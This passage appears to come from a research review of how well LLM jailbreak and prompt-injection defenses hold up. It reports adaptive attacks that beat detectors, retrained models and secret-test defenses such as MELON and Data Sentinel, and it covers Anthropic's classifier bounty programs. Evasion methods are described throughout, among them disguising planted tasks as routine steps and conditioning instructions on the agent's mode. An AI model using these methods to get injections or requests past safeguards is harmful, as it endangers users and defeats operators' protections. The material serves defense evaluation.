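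Eight hundred queries is far fewer than the 256,000 candidates GCG tries per suffix, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Each query takes more computation than a GCG candidate, because it runs a complete agent and a large model writes the text. But the search doesn't need the protected model's parameters or token probabilities.

### The twelve defenses

For eight of the defenses, Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an AI agent does a task for a user with tools such as email, a calendar or Slack. An attack succeeds if the agent does a different task, planted in the data it reads. The researchers replaced AgentDojo's fixed attack texts with their own. They used 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from the benchmark's Slack, travel and office suites, and left out its banking suite because they considered it less realistic.

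| Defense | Threat | Kind | Benchmark | Earlier or static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreak | Added prompt | HarmBench | 3–30% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | Retrained model | HarmBench | – | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Injection | Added prompt | AgentDojo | 28%, static | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Injection | Added prompt | AgentDojo | 21%, static | 95% |
| StruQ | Injection | Retrained model | Alpaca instructions | – | Every case tested |
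| MetaSecAlign | Injection | Retrained model | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Injection | Detector | AgentDojo | 15%, static | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Injection | Detector | AgentDojo | 26%, static | 94% |
| PIGuard | Injection | Detector | AgentDojo | 0%, static | 71% |
| Model Armor | Injection | Detector | AgentDojo | 28%, static | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Injection | Secret test | OpenPromptInject | Almost no attacks missed | Every case tested |
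| MELON | Injection | Secret test | AgentDojo | 0%, static | 89% |

In the rows marked "static", both figures come from Nasr and colleagues' own tests, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The earlier figure is from AgentDojo's fixed attack text, and the later one is from the search. In the other rows, the defenses' developers reported the earlier figure. For Circuit Breakers and StruQ, the paper shows the earlier result only in a chart.

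Nasr and colleagues report that most of the twelve defenses had near-zero attack success rates (ASR) in their original evaluations. When they ran static tests themselves, the results were more mixed. A fixed attack text, not adapted to any defense, worked on Gemini in 30% of scenarios without a defense and in 26% to 28% with Spotlighting, PromptGuard or Model Armor, so these three hardly helped. GPT-5 Mini resisted the same text in every scenario without a defense, so testing a defense on that model with this text would have given an ASR of 0% even if the defense did nothing.

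Only two of the twelve defenses address jailbreaks, and only one of those, RPO, works at inference time. The study therefore provides no direct evidence on perplexity filters, paraphrasing, SmoothLLM or output checks. Its results on prompt injection should also be applied to jailbreaks with care, because prompt injection doesn't usually require overcoming the model's training to refuse. For example, a planted request to send an email is harmless by itself, and sending emails is part of the agent's job. The attacker has to make the request seem to belong to the user's task.

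### Added prompts and retrained models

Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the agent's input with special delimiters and instructs the model to pay extra attention to them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Both are based on the idea that planted text works by distracting the model from the user's request.

Many of the attacks that beat these defenses presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task, such as a routine check or a log entry. An agent that believes this will do the planted task because it is still trying to complete the user's request, so repeating the request does not help.

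The search beat both defenses on at least 95% of scenarios with Gemini, but results varied with the model. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the ASR of the search and the second is utility, the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 74% | 75% / 72% | 100% / 57% | 96% / 73% |
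| Spotlighting | 99% / 75% | 47% / 76% | 99% / 39% | 99% / 68% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% / 73% | 69% / 75% | 100% / 54% | 99% / 79% |
| Protect AI | 90% / 39% | 81% / 42% | 94% / 29% | 94% / 34% |
| PIGuard | 71% / 39% | 49% / 54% | 61% / 31% | 64% / 38% |
| PromptGuard | 94% / 72% | 75% / 77% | 99% / 58% | 95% / 68% |
| Model Armor | 90% / 59% | 56% / 61% | 82% / 51% | 82% / 58% |
| MELON | 89% / 58% | 71% / 66% | 95% / 58% | 84% / 60% |

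MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is a separate model, a version of Llama-3.3 70B that its developers fine-tuned to ignore planted instructions. Comparing the two Llama columns in the first row therefore isolates the effect of the fine-tuning. Under the fixed attack text, the ASR was 35% for Llama and 5% for MetaSecAlign. Under the search, it was still 96% for MetaSecAlign, compared with 100% for Llama, although the median number of queries needed for the first success rose from 14 to 37.

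StruQ trains a model to treat part of its input as data and ignore any instructions there. Nasr and colleagues reused StruQ's original test of whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Their reinforcement-learning attacker wrote text to put in front of the data and was scored on how probable that text made the phrase. It succeeded in every case, mostly by imitating the kind of instructions a system's developer would write.

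All three retrained models learned from example attacks, some generated by simple rules and some by optimization. Nasr and colleagues compare them to image classifiers that were trained on a fixed set of weak attacks and were not robust to new ones. Retraining may still help when new attacks are generated throughout training, as it has for image classifiers, but none of the experiments above tested this for language models.

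### Detectors and their cost

Four of the twelve defenses are detectors, which are classifiers that block text they label unsafe. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard each fine-tune BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial Google product whose design is not public.

The search received each detector's verdict and confidence score, which shows whether a change made the text look less suspicious. An attacker could get both for the three open detectors by running copies on his own computer. Assuming that he could also get them for Model Armor is more generous to the attacker.

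Many of the texts that got through looked like ordinary office notes about company procedure. They contained no openly harmful request or instruction to ignore the user. A detector that checks only the note itself has little evidence of an attack, and one strict enough to flag it would also flag real notes about procedure.

PIGuard was the hardest of the twelve to beat. It reduced the attack success rate to 71% on Gemini and to between 49% and 64% on the other three models. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%, although its developers had designed it to avoid blocking harmless text. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether its advantage would remain at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Some of the advantage may come from the agent doing less, since an agent that cannot read a calendar entry cannot follow an instruction planted in it.

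Protect AI reduced utility about as much and gave less protection. In some scenarios it misclassified the secret that the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and removed it from the agent's input. This made the theft impossible for a reason unrelated to detecting the attacker, so the researchers excluded these scenarios from Protect AI's ASR.

The reassessment concludes that all the detectors substantially harm utility, but its PromptGuard results don't support this. With PromptGuard, the Gemini agent completed 72% of ordinary tasks, against 74% without a defense, and GPT-5 Mini did slightly better with it than without. PromptGuard seems to have flagged few inputs of any kind, since the fixed attack text also worked about as often with it as without it on all four models.

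Nasr and colleagues state that their attacks also got past several guardrails at once. The combinations in their results add an external defense to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. The search attack still succeeded in 64% to 99% of scenarios, and PIGuard was again the most protective external defense.

### Secrets the attacker is not supposed to know

Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test on incoming data. They rely on the attacker not knowing what the test is.

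Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the data that follows. If an instruction in the data takes over the model, the model should fail to repeat the key, and the system flags the data. The detector was fine-tuned against simulated attackers and reportedly missed almost none of the attacks in its original evaluation, including GCG.

Nasr and colleagues used two ordinary tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and deciding whether it is spam. They assigned the protected model one of the tasks, and the attacker had to add a prefix to the data that made it do the other. The reinforcement-learning score added two quantities:

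score = perplexity of the wanted answer + 1.5 × perplexity of the secret key in the detector

The attacker tries to minimize both terms. The second term is lower for prefixes that still let the detector repeat the key, so the attack optimizes against the protected model and the detector together, as attacks on perplexity filters do with weighted losses.

The attacker model did badly at first because the system refused its simple prompts and gave them all the same low score. Partway through training it found a few prefixes that partly worked, and it then improved quickly. In the end, the protected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense, and the attack evaded the detector every time. The successful prefix redefined what the task's labels meant instead of ordering the model to abandon its task, so there was no takeover for the detector to flag.

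MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarize the data that the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, such as sending an email to a certain address, MELON flags it, because the user's request can't be the reason, so the data must contain an instruction.

An attack therefore has to work in the real run and fail in the second one:

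P(success) = P(action in the real run) × P(no such action in the second run, given the action in the real run)

A planted order that works regardless of context is unlikely to get past MELON, because it also works in the comparison run. The search still got past MELON in 76% of scenarios on Llama-3.3 70B without any information about the defense, because some of its texts happened to work only in the real run. When the researchers gave the search full details of MELON, it quickly found a more reliable method, planting an instruction that applies only if the agent is not summarizing. This raised the attack success rate to 95%.

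The paper's text gives both figures, but its results table gives only the 95% and doesn't note that this attacker knew the defense. One of the published attacks on MELON with Gemini contains the same kind of condition, so the table's other MELON figures, 71% to 89%, probably come from informed attackers too. An attacker who had never heard of MELON would likely do worse, though 76% is already high for a defense that depends on attackers not knowing about it.

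### GPT-5 Mini

GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant of the four models. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defense and in 47% to 81% with one. The 81% was against Protect AI's detector, but the researchers calculated it on fewer scenarios, so it does not mean that the detector helped the attacker.

Nasr and colleagues write that the two prompting defenses offer no improvement over the undefended model. This fairly describes the results on Gemini, Llama and MetaSecAlign, but Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini lowered the ASR from 75% to 47%, or from about 60 of the 80 scenarios to about 38. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios, but part of it could be due to chance in the search, which ran once per scenario and varies a good deal from run to run.

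The researchers believe they could also reach a high ASR on GPT-5 Mini with a bigger budget, for example by running several searches in parallel, but they did not test this. Most searches stopped improving long before the 800th query, so starting new searches looks more promising than running each one longer.

The choice of model mattered more than most of the defenses. GPT-5 Mini with no defense had a lower ASR than Gemini with any of them except PIGuard. Attackers usually needed only a few dozen more queries when a defense was added. The median number of queries to a first success on Gemini was 13 without a defense and between 14 and 46 with one. On GPT-5 Mini it was 58 without a defense, and ranged from 38 with prompt sandwiching to 110 with MELON. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate how hard the stronger combinations were to break.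 A service might notice a hundred suspicious attempts, but an attacker who plans to plant text in someone else's inbox can often practice on their own account first.

### People against the search

The competition had 40 challenges. In each one, a competitor wrote text that the website planted in an agent's data, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions live. The environment checked automatically whether the attack had worked, and human judges handled appeals. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so competitors had an incentive to shorten texts that already worked. The shortest successful text in a challenge also won $200, and first place overall won $8,000.

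Competitors did not know which model they faced or whether a defense was in place, but they still beat every challenge. The paper reports 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

Most submissions failed, however. For five defenses, the researchers ran the same pair of tasks with and without the defense on six model configurations each, and calculated the share of submissions that succeeded:

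| Defense | Configurations where the rate rose with the defense | Where it fell | No change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 1 | 5 | 0 | 11.1% → 0.4% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9.3% → 23.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5.3% → 12.0% |
| Spotlighting | 4 | 2 | 0 | 28.8% → 43.7% |
| Protect AI | 4 | 0 | 2 | 12.8% → 32.5% |

In 17 of the 30 comparisons, attackers had a higher success rate against the defended system than against the undefended one. The difference must come mostly from who submitted what rather than from the defenses, because a detector such as PromptGuard can only block text and so can hardly make a given text more likely to work. The rate rises when a competitor keeps shortening a successful text and falls when one submits many hopeless attempts. Some competitors may also have solved the undefended version first and reused their text against the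 defended one.

The success rate per submission is also the wrong measure of safety when an attacker can keep trying. It stayed at or below 1.4% on the GPT-5 Mini configurations, with or without a defense, and rounded to 0.0% on two GPT-5 configurations, with or without Protect AI. If competitors did beat every challenge, the 0.0% rates reflect a few successes among thousands of attempts.

MELON is the exception in the table, possibly because competitors didn't know it was there and so had no reason to write text that affects the agent differently when it is summarizing. The search found that trick quickly once it had a description of the defense. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of any defense, though they did not do so in their own competition.

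The reassessment also compared people with the search on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one competitor broke each of the 29. The search broke 20 (69%), using up to 800 queries per scenario, while the best participants needed as few as 50.

This comparison favors people, because the search had one run at each scenario while up to several hundred competitors attacked it. If each of 500 people had only a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

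1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Three people attempted all 29 scenarios, so comparing the search with them is fairer than comparing it with the whole crowd. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. So the search did about as well as a dedicated individual, and the crowd's advantage came from its size and variety. This comparison is approximate, since people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

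The search tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats such as poems and program code, and disguises such as fake system logs. People had already published these kinds of tricks or posted them online, and the search discovered none that were new to the researchers.

The competition covered only prompt injection, but earlier evidence on human jailbreaks supports the same conclusion. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), people who spread a jailbreak over several messages achieved an ASR above 70% on HarmBench against defenses with reported single-digit rates under automated single-message attacks. The paper's dataset contains 2,912 prompts across 537 successful conversations, an average of about 5.4 per conversation. An automated attack limited to one message can't find a jailbreak that builds up over a conversation, however large its budget.

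### Which defenses the study left out

Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, not at random, so a result that holds for most of the twelve may not hold for most published defenses. They also warn against comparing the defenses, because they mostly followed the evaluation in each defense's original paper. For example, the 100% for Circuit Breakers counts harmful answers on HarmBench, while the 96% for MetaSecAlign counts actions by an agent, so the four-point difference does not show that MetaSecAlign is more robust.

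The reassessment's largest omission is plan-then-execute defenses, such as CaMeL, Tool Filter and IPIGuard. In these designs, the agent chooses its tools and their order before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks for a summary of today's meetings, the plan contains no step that sends an email, and text in a calendar entry can't add one. The researchers skipped these defenses because the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

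Five of the fourteen researchers had also helped to develop CaMeL, but the team's reason for leaving it out is technical and plausible. They do not present such designs as a complete solution, because a fixed plan suits only some tasks. If the user asks the agent to read an email and do whatever it requests, the plan has to depend on the email, so either the protection disappears or the agent can't do the job. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on such scenarios, where the planted text has some influence on what the agent does next.

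## Constitutional classifiers under paid human attack

Most of the defenses discussed so far faced determined attackers only after publication. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead paid people to attack its filter before publishing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the filter and the results.

The filter consists of two language models fine-tuned to recognize dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the protected model writes it. Llama Guard, by contrast, covers many kinds of harm.

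### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list, in plain English, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. High-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. Developers turn the list into a filter in four steps:

1. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
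2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and rewords the examples and puts some of them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless text from contractors and fine-tune the two classifiers on everything.

When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting examples by hand. Including the list of permitted content improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the developers set the blocking threshold by the number of false alarms. A classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without raising more false alarms.

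The prompt classifier also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. This addresses the weakness Glukhov and colleagues identified in filters that check only the answer.

Chat services display an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to estimate after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If p_t is its estimate after token t, and y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, training minimizes

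loss = λ × (loss for predicting the next token) + Σ (cross-entropy between y and p_t), summed over all t

The second term rewards the classifier for recognizing harm early. During training, the developers gradually replace p_t with the highest estimate so far, because a service cannot reverse its decision to stop an answer.

A streaming filter might still stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues checked this by cutting off blocked answers where the classifier would have stopped them. In about 1.2% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the part a user would have seen was already harmful.

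### The bounty program

Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop **universal jailbreaks**, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They reasoned that a novice who wants to build a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell whether an answer is correct, so getting an occasional answer helps much less than having a reliable method.

They illustrated this with a model of a 50-step process in which a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Without the filter, the novice's chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the filter lets through full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest, which was roughly the best participant's result, the average chance per step falls to 77% and the chance of finishing falls to about two in a million. The model assumes that steps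 are independent and that nobody retries failed steps, so the size of the drop means little.

Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants to attack the system, and 183 were active. They received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system's architecture. A single jailbreak that got answers to all ten could earn up to $15,000. Language models graded each answer against a list of the information an unrestricted model would give, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unrestricted model's. Participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

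Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports, which may be too high. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low for skilled attackers.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and no jailbreak got passing answers to all ten questions. Nine got passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report covered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining reports. One report seemed to succeed completely, but a software error had let participants see up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

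Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that only a single universal jailbreak counted as success. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants extracted some harmful information. They add that the grader gave credit for long or loosely related answers, so many passing answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

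### The cost of the filter

The system that withstood the bounty program refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the program shows how well a very strict filter resists human attackers.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on a chemical-weapons constitution with a longer list of permitted content. They tested these on automatically composed jailbreak prompts, some using techniques absent from the training data. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the attack success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them.

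This was a static test. Some prompts were written to get around classifiers in general, but nobody optimized them against this system. The researchers also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, which appears to be the one they tested on.

The new classifiers cost much less than the old ones. They refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19, a difference that was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. The refusals fell mostly on people who ask about chemistry:

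| Harmless text | Share blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| MMLU chemistry questions, at school and college level | 1.5% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry questions, at graduate level | 26% |

The rates in the first and third rows are in addition to the model's own refusals. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, so more computing power could reduce this mistaken blocking.

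### The public demonstration

Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to public attack from February 3 to 10, 2025, in a test with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people passed the first level, so the participant count may leave out those who didn't. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. It judged that the other two had needed different approaches for different questions or otherwise fell short of the contest's definition. It paid the four a total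 of $55,000.

The demonstration helped attackers by giving them immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although it could update them in normal use. A corrected version of the grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

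Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later summarized these tests as a bug bounty program in which participants found one universal jailbreak. Participants found it during the public demonstration, after the earlier, longer bounty program had produced none.

### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an **exchange classifier**, which reads the answer together with the prompt because some answers look harmless on their own.

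Reading every exchange with a capable model is expensive, so the researchers then added a cheaper classifier that reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the better one. In the final version, the cheap classifier is a **linear probe**, a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The protected model computes these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. If the probe flags an exchange, the system combines both scores:

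final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and the larger classifier are therefore closer to failing independently, which makes stacking them more useful.

Paid participants attacked each version, with top prizes between $25,000 and $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer:

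| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks covering all eight questions | Production traffic refused | Compute relative to the first generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, re-tested | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

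The result in the first row differs from the early 2025 findings. With more time and a larger prize, participants found four universal jailbreaks in a first-generation system, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates.

The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but one jailbreak is too few to rank it. If it were as weak as the first generation, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers as a group is somewhat stronger. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first generation's rate. This comparison is still rough because the protected models, questions and prizes changed between tests.

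According to a footnote to the zero result for the two-stage system, experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the ICLR website appears to call this version "production-grade", which would explain why the abstract's figures differ from those of the final system.

Automated attacks then became a more serious problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported what it believes was the first fully automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers. The attacker learned only whether the system had blocked each input. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the same attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with 25 harmful biology prompts. It found that 92% to 100% of exchanges got past the latest deployed classifier, while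 the models lost less than 5% of their performance.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system also protected Sonnet 4.5, though possibly with a different classifier. Their participants found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, so even well-paid human testers can miss what a specialist team finds with automated search.

### Why the results differ from those of other defenses

Constitutional classifiers held out much longer than the four trained detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke. The difference does not show that trained classifiers are generally robust, because the conditions favored Anthropic in four ways:

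- The harm is narrow. A classifier that only has to recognize information about a few kinds of weapons has an easier job than one that has to distinguish a planted instruction from an ordinary office note.
- The classifiers are large and expensive to train. Anthropic fine-tuned them from its own commercial models on large amounts of synthetic data, whereas three of the four detectors were built on BERT. Robustness rose consistently with the size of the classifier.
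- Attackers did not get the classifiers' scores, which Nasr and colleagues' search had for all four detectors. AISI's attack shows that a determined attacker can manage without them.
- Anthropic can update the system. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company reports that government testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, and that it used the findings to improve the safeguards.

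Updates make a jailbreak less valuable, since it may stop working, but they also limit any measured result to the version tested. Anthropic also runs a permanent bounty program and pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic designed the filter, chose the questions, defined success and graded most of the answers. It also had a commercial reason to want a good result, because its safety policy lets it release models with dangerous capabilities only if its safeguards reduce the risk enough, and it hoped these classifiers would help meet that condition. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security reasons, so outsiders cannot rebuild the system to check the figures.

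The result depended most on how success was defined. The bounty program required a jailbreak to work on all ten questions, although the researchers defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority. Nine reports covered more than six questions, and some of them might have counted as high-risk under the standard that Cunningham and colleagues used a year later. "No universal jailbreak" is therefore accurate for the bounty program, but it makes the filter look stronger than the individual answers do.

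However, Anthropic published results that weakened its case, including the 44% refusal rate, the winning jailbreak from the demonstration and the four found on re-testing. It also gave government testers access to several versions, and AISI's attack came from outside the company.

Anthropic has since used a finer scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in its Fable model. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, reports that the company opened a bounty program for these jailbreaks. It rates each one partly by how easily others could discover it, how readily they could automate it, and how many kinds of request it works on. A scale like this gives credit for the partial jailbreaks that the 2025 criterion left out.

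## Whether defense papers repeated the errors of image-classifier research

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, but most defense papers rely on attacks that the defense's own developers ran. Researchers who defended image classifiers also tested their own defenses. In the attacks they studied, someone changes a picture, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that the classifier labels it wrongly. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested defenses against such changes and found that most of the original tests had been too weak.

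### Ten detectors in 2017

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors of altered images, drawn from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. Even a generic attack, aimed only at the classifier, showed that six were much weaker than their developers believed.

Carlini and Wagner then wrote a loss for each detector, so that the altered image had to fool both the classifier and the detector. All ten detectors failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The least effective used a second neural network to spot altered images. One of these was 98% accurate when the attacker ignored it, but an attacker who included it in the loss succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% more.

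According to the study, most of the papers erred by using early, weak attacks and not testing an attacker who knew about the detector. Some tested only on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and their results often did not hold for color photographs. The code for seven of the ten detectors was not public, and the developers did not supply it on request.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the obvious way to write an adaptive attack can make a defense look stronger than it is. One detector ran the classifier many times with parts of it randomly switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied. When they attacked it with their first combined loss, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then rewrote the loss as an average over many fixed random settings, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

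### Nine defenses in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defenses trained the classifier on altered images, and their claims held.

In three cases, the original test left out part of the defense or attacked it with a poor optimizer. The table shows the share of attacked images that the classifier still labeled correctly:

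| Defense | Original test | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | Optimized against a few fixed resizing patterns | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | No attack on the whole system | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a string of bits, with training on altered images | A purpose-built attack for inputs of this kind | 80% | 30% |

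The developers of the resizing defense had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging over random patterns at each step. PixelDefend's developers had likewise ruled out attacking the whole system because its derivatives were hard to compute.

In the original tests of thermometer encoding, images optimized on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while an attacker with full access to the defended model cut it only to 80%. More knowledge should never make an attack weaker, so these results already showed that the full-access attack was poor. In the re-test, the same training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%, and the defense did worse.

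This warning sign is less useful for language models. PAIR, which needs only the model's answers, beat GCG in the adaptive test of RPO on Vicuna, but in published tests on the same benchmark it also beat GCG when the model had no defense. PAIR's lead over GCG therefore doesn't show that the defense is hindering GCG's optimizer.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests in 2020

By 2020 most image researchers had accepted that they needed adaptive tests. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. The first two figures come from the studies by Carlini and Wagner and by Athalye and colleagues, which each examined a small group of papers.

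The 2020 study covered thirteen defenses from three major conferences. Almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks, but the researchers found stronger attacks on every one. They used only known techniques and concluded that the problem was the developers' method rather than a lack of tools. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

Other errors were harder to see. One defense used a separate detector for each type of object. Its evaluation seemed sound, and the re-testers at first expected the defense to hold. But the developers' adaptive attack tried to raise the scores of all the detectors at once, although an attacker only has to fool the detector for the label the classifier chose. An attack aimed at that one detector cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

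Another defense was tested with an adaptive attack that had four loss terms, which an optimizer is unlikely to satisfy together. The developers' code also left out a standard step of the attack algorithm. The problem was visible in their own results, where attacks using two losses that usually perform about equally well succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time.

Code was easier to get by then. The code for all thirteen defenses had been published or was supplied on request, which is how the re-testers found the missing step.

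### The same errors in language-model papers

The faults in these studies fall into three groups, and papers on language-model defenses contain all of them:

- **Missing:** the developers ran no adaptive test.
- **Weak:** they attacked the defense itself, but with an optimizer, loss or budget that was too poor to find attacks that existed.
- **Mismatched:** they optimized against something other than the system that users would face, such as an imitation of the defense, one part of it, or the model with the defense switched off.

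The table sorts fourteen defenses by these errors. The percentages are attack success rates (ASRs) unless stated otherwise, and the two results in a row often come from different models and judges:

| Error | Defense | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Perplexity filter, whole prompt | Caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks, using prompt length as well | 99.3% |
| Missing | Self-reminders | Proposed against jailbreak prompts for ChatGPT | 100% |
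| Missing | LLM Self Defense | "Virtually 0" | Cleared 99% of harmful requests with a GCG suffix |
| Missing | PromptGuard | 26%, static | 94% |
| Missing | MELON | 0%, static | 89% |
| Weak | Perplexity filter, windowed | About 20% of adapted attacks passed | 67% and 84%, with LatentBreak |
| Weak | In-context defense (ICD) | 20% to 75% | 100% |
| Weak | Prompt adversarial tuning (PAT) | 18% to 37% | 98% to 100% |
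| Weak | RPO | 1% with GCG, 20% with PAIR | 98% |
| Weak | Data Sentinel | Almost no attacks missed | Every case tested |
| Weak | JBShield | 0% | Up to 53.4% |
| Mismatched | Retokenization | Adapted attack beat the ordinary one on one model of three | 24% to 76%, with persuasive prompts |
| Mismatched | SmoothLLM | Adapted attack did no better than ordinary GCG | At least 80% |
| Mismatched | SelfDefend, direct version | 8%, against the checker alone | 32%, against the whole system in the same paper |

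Both figures for PromptGuard and MELON come from Nasr and colleagues, who list the papers on these defenses among those that reused fixed collections of attack prompts. Self-reminders are in the first group because Nasr and colleagues also cite Xie and colleagues for this practice.

Nasr and colleagues describe the original tests of the twelve defenses they examined only as "weaker or static", so it is unclear whether Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, Protect AI, PIGuard and Model Armor had a weak adaptive test or none.

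Paraphrasing, back-translation and Anthropic's system do not fit any group. Researchers tested paraphrasing and back-translation with adaptive attacks and reported how much the attacks weakened them. Anthropic had people attack its complete system.

It is hard to tell from a published success rate whether a test was weak or mismatched, because a mismatch alone can bring a strong attack's rate below 10%, as Chen and colleagues found with the perplexity filter. ICD and PAT may therefore belong in the third group, since nobody has established why attacks succeeded so much less often in their first adaptive tests than in the later one.

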